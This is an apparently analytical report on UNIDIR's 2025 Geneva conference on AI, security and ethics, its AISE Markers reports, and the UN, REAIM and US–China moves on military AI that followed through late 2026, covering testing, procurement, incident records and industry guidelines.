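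"Secure" in ACTS also differs from "security" in Fawcett's tests, where it means resisting attack. Kerstin Vignard and Jane Pinelis of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory gave a talk on this sort of confusion. They distinguished responsible AI, which covers the requirements for a system and the duties of the people around it, from AI assurance, the process of measuring and showing how far the system meets stated requirements. For example, responsible AI may require that an operator be able to stop the system, and assurance would then measure how often and how quickly the stop command works.

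Responsible AI needs assurance so that people can check whether its promises are kept. Assurance also needs responsible AI, because testers could otherwise certify that a system meets a harmful specification. Vignard and Pinelis preferred to aim for trustworthiness, meaning that a system, when used correctly, reliably does what it should and does not do what it should not. Using the system in a new setting requires new evidence that it is trustworthy. Their definition does not cover misuse by tired or frightened operators, which an army has to expect.

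Testing also requires someone to decide what counts as a pass. Michael Karimian of Microsoft said reliability needs a common definition and measurable thresholds. David Sully of Advai said the question of what counts as robustness was "currently unanswered".

Paree Zarolia of Google described her company's safety practices for language models, which produce plausible text that may be false. Google uses people and other models to look for harmful outputs. Google's research found that about one in seven users assume unlabelled content is unmodified, so if only some producers label their AI-generated content, unlabelled fakes may become more convincing.

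### Records after an incident and after retirement

Drexx Laggui of the Philippines' Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center argued that an investigation into an AI incident has to start with the purchase of the system. Investigators first need the procurement documents, specifications, test results, and a record of known problems and how the developers dealt with them. Next they need the training data, the source code (including any open-source components), and the research papers behind the method. Operating logs then help them reconstruct what happened.

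These records are hard to use because armies classify many of them and large models produce more logs than people can read without help from other AI systems. Laggui concluded that accountability depends on explainability, meaning that investigators can follow a system's reasoning. This is too strong as a general rule, since an investigator could trace the trading failure to the eighth server from installation records alone. Explainability matters more when everything worked as installed and investigators need to know why a model classified a bus as a military vehicle.

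Records must be kept after a system is retired. Alexi Drew of the Red Cross said there is no agreed definition of an AI system's life cycle, and retirement has received the least attention of any stage. The Bellagio paper had warned about passing old systems to new owners. Afina and Mannsperger add that a retired system may still hold training data, logs and records of past engagement decisions, and that someone could reactivate its capabilities. Commanders who relied on it also need to know when it is no longer available.

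These concerns conflict. Wiping a system protects secrets and stops others from reusing it, but it can destroy evidence about a strike before investigators examine it. A purchase contract could specify who keeps the records and for how long.

### The Dutch defence strategy

Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry gave the most detailed national account. The ministry's 2023 strategy covers data science as well as AI, because simpler techniques may work better where data is scarce. It relies on computing infrastructure, data governance, skills and a culture of using data.

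Van der Vlugt said that data governance takes about 80 per cent of the effort needed to get an AI system working. Data governance covers who is responsible for data and the rules for using it. Afina and Mannsperger give no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as a practitioner's estimate. The ministry sets a central framework and leaves each command responsible for its own data, since land, sea, air, space and cyber operations produce different kinds. When the ministry built a digital model of its naval vessels with outside researchers, the main technical challenge was deciding which data to include.

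The ministry starts with logistics and business operations, where planning systems already keep data well organized. Autonomous systems, intelligence analysis and military decision-making come later. This order lets staff learn where mistakes usually do less harm. However, the experience may not transfer well, because enemies have a strong incentive to corrupt the data that an intelligence system collects, unlike the stock records an army controls itself.

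Van der Vlugt's ministry also had to adjust its plan when tens of thousands of military personnel began using public language models that were not designed for sensitive government information. It responded by developing a version with no internet connection. The ministry found culture the hardest part to change, because officers are used to relying on experience and seniority. In simulation exercises, officers compare the decisions they make alone with those they make with AI. The strategy cannot remove the ministry's dependence on private companies, which own much of the infrastructure its data runs on.

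### The technology companies' panel

UN News reported that UN experts and leaders of "big tech" companies wanted the AI race to slow down, but there is little evidence that the company leaders did. Afina and Mannsperger attribute that view to one panellist, Jibu Elias of Mozilla, who trains future developers. He criticised the habit of building fast and dealing with harm afterwards, and argued that a slower pace would give people time to anticipate problems. Karimian of Microsoft, which co-sponsored the conference, focused instead on safeguards and firms' duty to share lessons with each other. He cited Microsoft's limits on police use of real-time facial recognition.

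Valli replied that regulation almost always lags behind technology and that rules in one jurisdiction will not stop development elsewhere. He wanted governments to decide which values and legal standards are non-negotiable and hold to them however fast the technology develops. He acknowledged his company's commercial interest: "We are a private company – we look for profitability as well."

His argument is a good objection to a national rule meant to halt development worldwide, but not to a rule about what a country's own forces may buy. A defence ministry can refuse an untested system whatever its rivals do, although it may fear losing an advantage. It can also assign duties by contract, which matters because, as Valli pointed out, a developer may bear no formal responsibility when a state adapts a commercial product for military use.

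A ministry needs people who can judge the tests if it is to refuse an untested system. Sully said that far more people learn to build AI than to find out how it fails, so buyers often cannot check what developers tell them. He also said that making these systems go wrong is "not as difficult as people sometimes think". Working out how often a system will fail in a particular operation takes much more skill than finding one failure. Advai would gain if ministries heeded his warning and hired outside testers. Elias, who did not sell testing, wanted defence institutions and regulators to build their own independent testing capacity. Moses Khanyile of Stellenbosch University warned that they would have to keep paying for it, because models, data and methods of attack all change after a system enters service.

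## After the conference: UNIDIR's reports and government action to December 2026

UNIDIR published its record of these arguments in June 2026, about fifteen months after the conference. By then the Secretary-General had reported on military AI and the General Assembly had passed a second resolution, so the published record came too late to inform either.

### The AISE Markers reports

The record consists of three reports called the AISE Markers, after UNIDIR's abbreviation for the conference. Afina and Mannsperger wrote all three, drawing on the talks, posters and audience comments. They meant the series to connect one conference to the next, so each report describes where one part of the debate stood in March 2025 and ends with questions for the 2026 conference.

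| Report | Subject | Questions for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark I | Governance | What should the UN do, and in what form? Who should take part, including from industry? Which solutions could cover a system's whole life cycle? How much do regional differences matter? |
| Benchmark II | Technology | How reliable must a system be before an army uses it, and who checks? How can testing requirements become purchasing standards? When do separately tested systems become risky in combination? |
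| Benchmark III | Use cases | What human element does each use of AI require, especially now that AI agents exist? Who should deal with AI outside weapons? Which rules belong at which level of government? What guidance do buyers, commanders and lawyers need? |

Several of these questions predate the conference. The Bellagio paper had already called for procurement guidelines and a study of the human role, but the questions about AI agents and combined systems are more specific than anything in that paper's six themes.

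The reports are most useful as a guide to who argued what, because the footnotes attribute most views to a named speaker. They are less reliable as minutes. One footnote in Benchmark I places the ambassadors' panel on the first day, while others correctly place it on the second. The main text often restates a speaker's argument as a general truth, so it can be hard to tell whether a claim is the speaker's or the authors'. Some of the material also postdates the conference. A report on the state of the debate in March 2025 cites a UNICEF article from January 2026 to support a passage about inclusivity.

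The two authors work in the UNIDIR programme that organised the conference, and the head of that programme, Giacomo Persi Paoli, reviewed their drafts. Afina was also a panellist. Her legal argument about the human element appears in two of the three reports, and Benchmark I introduces it as "an alternative view", with her name in the footnote. Under UNIDIR's disclaimer, the authors alone are responsible for the views in the text, which no government negotiated or approved. The "shared understandings" mentioned in UNIDIR's summary are what the two researchers judged the speakers to have in common.

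UNIDIR's article on the 2025 conference also lists six other publications, none of which reports on the conference. They include the Bellagio paper, a report on the 2024 regional consultations, a briefing note on the first General Assembly resolution and a study of 18 military uses of AI outside weapons. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* (2025) does not report on the conference either. It offers a ten-step road map for governing military AI and draws on several years of the institute's research.

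Two pieces of outside work are more directly connected to the conference. According to Afina and Mannsperger, the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, first presented its planned manual on the law that applies to AI in warfare publicly at the conference. The project had already begun by then. Davidovic's 2025 article on human roles in AI warfare builds on conversations she had in Geneva.

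### From the Secretary-General's report to the first UN exchange

Guterres issued his report on military AI (A/80/78) on 5 June 2025, about ten weeks after the conference. Bruun and colleagues note that it was his first on the subject. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, states were to discuss the report's conclusions, including those on opportunities, challenges, proposals for norms and next steps.

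UNIDIR (2026) describes the conference as "a channel for substantive input" into governance initiatives, but does not name a submission to the Secretary-General that changed as a result. Such influence is hard to prove because diplomats can use an argument they heard at a conference without saying where it came from. Guterres would have written his report even without the conference, since the Assembly had ordered it three months earlier.

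The Dutch foreign ministry set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first REAIM summit in 2023. Its 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers, all serving in a personal capacity, worked on the technology, international stability, decision-making and responsibility, and governance. Afina and Mannsperger describe how the technology group explored sorting military uses of AI by where an operation takes place, by whether it happens in peace, in war or in the "grey zone" between them, and by the type of activity. A planner could then set different requirements for a peacetime supply program and a targeting tool in an offensive. The commission also started from the view that existing international law applies, including human rights and environmental law.

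GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design*, the commission's final report, appeared in September 2025. In February and March, the commission had asked outsiders to look for weaknesses in the draft, and it took a second round of comments in July and August. UNIDIR gave the commission a panel on the first day of the Geneva conference, near the end of the first round. The audience may have prompted some changes, but the commission had been working for two years and had consulted people in many other places.

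The General Assembly returned to military AI on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. In the resolution, it decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on the Secretary-General's conclusions. The United Nations lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia as abstaining.

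The resolution won eight more votes than its predecessor but lost the support of the United States, which had voted for the first one. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the text started down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The United States was objecting to where the talks might lead, since the resolution itself arranged only three days of them and a summary by UNODA.

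On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a new resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It demanded that states keep human control and oversight of those systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. The American vote is compatible with the Biden–Xi understanding of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covered the whole system of command and communications and restated the goal of disarmament, so a government could oppose it and still want a human to make the final decision.

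Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026, after another series of regional consultations. UNIDIR reported on those consultations too, and Afina and Mannsperger cite its finding that some states doubted whether a forum outside the UN could sustain talks between governments in the long term. Kozyulin, speaking as an academic, had made a related objection in Geneva. The consultations show that some governments shared part of his unease about REAIM, though not necessarily his reasons.

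The exchange arranged under resolution 80/58 took place on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. UNIDIR's 2025 conference also carried the UN's name, but it was a meeting of speakers, not member states.

The United States did not attend, although the applications at issue included its Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during air strikes between February and April 2026. At the 2025 conference, Yuyin Liu of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association had used Maven's history to show how quickly civilian software can become military. According to Liu, the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 by adapting a commercial image-recognition algorithm that anyone could find online, and had a tool for warfare within a month.

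Many participants in the exchange argued that AI speeds up decisions in combat and leaves less time for human judgment, which makes escalation and civilian deaths more likely. They disagreed about the remedy, with proposals ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure. Klare reports that participants broadly agreed only that more consultations would be useful. Song Si-jin of South Korea asked states to spend the next few months considering what the Assembly should do in the autumn.

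### The 2026 conference

UNIDIR opened its second conference in Geneva the next morning, so diplomats who had come for the exchange could stay for it. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) lists 60 people from outside the institute on the agenda, including one who only gave a lunchtime demonstration, up from 53 in 2025. The number of five-minute lightning talks rose from 6 to 16. UNIDIR no longer organised the programme around the six Bellagio themes. The first day covered the basics of the technology and its uses, and the second covered the views of different groups and next steps.

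The mix of speakers changed more than their number. Russia sent a serving diplomat, Denis Zhuikov, who joined Brazilian and Egyptian colleagues on a panel on levels of governance. Shen and Song returned for the closing panel, this time with the French ambassador, Anne Lazar-Sury. As in 2025, no US government official was on the agenda.

Arms companies, which had been largely missing from the first programme, took part this time. Helsing, a European defence AI company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, each had a speaker on a panel about industry practice, and Palantir gave a demonstration. Another panel discussed the role of investors, who can put pressure on a company before any regulator does. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave a 40-minute interview. His agency's inspectors check nuclear material, and Baek had argued that nobody could yet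 do the same for AI.

Some sessions correspond closely to the questions in the AISE Markers. The panel with Zhuikov, which Afina moderated, discussed which rules belong at which level. Three consecutive lightning talks covered AI agents in cyber defence, in decision support, and as tools that an attacker can turn against their owner. The talks had fifteen minutes in total, which is little time for a technology that Davidovic thinks could break the link between a commander's intention and a strike. No session title mentions the risk of combining separately tested systems.

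This overlap probably exists because the same small team at UNIDIR wrote the questions and ran the conference. The reports are unlikely to have caused it, since they came out in the same month as the conference, too late to guide people who had already submitted abstracts.

Some companies also returned. Microsoft's Michael Karimian sat on the industry panel, and Ben Fawcett of Advai came back to give a half-hour session called "Advai Model Arena: Redefining how defence evaluates and procures AI". The title names his company's product, so an audience of potential buyers had more reason than in 2025 to treat his talk as a sales pitch.

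UNIDIR's own account of the event calls it "a catalyst for action" but gives no attendance figure and reports no conclusions.

### A voluntary framework for industry

Most of UNIDIR's work in this field addresses governments. The exception is the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, which it is developing with the UN human rights office to turn existing international law and norms into steps that companies can carry out. The two bodies are consulting companies and governments. In June 2026 UNIDIR described the framework as voluntary guidelines still in development.

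The idea goes back at least to Bellagio, where participants suggested a voluntary code as one option. The 2025 conference probably contributed too. Tim Engelhardt and Isabel Ebert of the human rights office spoke there about what states and companies each owe the people whose data they use. They drew on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted unanimously in 2011. Afina and Mannsperger list the framework's launch among the milestones between the two conferences, but they don't credit the first conference for it.

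The data recommendations in Benchmark I suggest what such guidelines might contain. A company would collect no more data than it needs for a stated purpose, and would check for possible harm to human rights before and after a sale. It would have a procedure for reporting data leaks and misuse of data by customers. It would also keep records that investigators could use after an incident, as Laggui had wanted buyers to do.

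Companies could do all of this now, but the framework would be voluntary. Defence ministries could strengthen it by writing it into their contracts, as they can already do with testing. Microsoft helps to fund the UNIDIR programme developing the framework and is the kind of company the guidelines would cover, which creates a conflict of interest to manage. The human rights office's involvement offers some protection against lenient drafting. Its representative, Wafa Ben Hassine, shared the industry panel at the 2026 conference with Microsoft, Helsing and Kongsberg.

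### Decisions in autumn 2026

The UN adopted South Korea and the Netherlands' resolution on military AI for a third year in the autumn, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The announcement dates from early November, which suggests the vote was in the First Committee, since the full Assembly voted on the two earlier resolutions in December. The service lists "structured dialogue" among the article's keywords, so the sponsors may want more regular talks than the June exchange. It also calls the text the UN's only resolution on AI in the military, overlooking the 2025 resolution on nuclear command.

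The resolutions' two sponsors also hosted the first two REAIM summits, which is good evidence for Song's view of REAIM as an incubator. The resolutions also show that the UN process has its own sponsors and timetable, which UNIDIR's conference did little to shape.

Separate talks on LAWS ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). American and Russian opposition weakened the agreement, and states left open whether the regulations would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Extending the talks may slow the wider debate on military AI. France had opposed any new process before the LAWS talks' mandate expired in 2026, and if it applies the same reasoning to the extended work, it could oppose one until 2028.

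The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel is a standard confidence-building measure, of the kind Kori had proposed for the border between India and China. There is no sign that either government took the idea from Geneva. Three months before the announcement, the 2026 conference held a half-hour session on American and Chinese norms with Xiao Qian of Tsinghua and R. David Edelman of MIT and the Brookings Institution. However, experts from both countries had already been meeting for years.

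Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The two phrases could require different things, because an officer who approves a list of targets without time to check it is involved in the decision but has little control over it.
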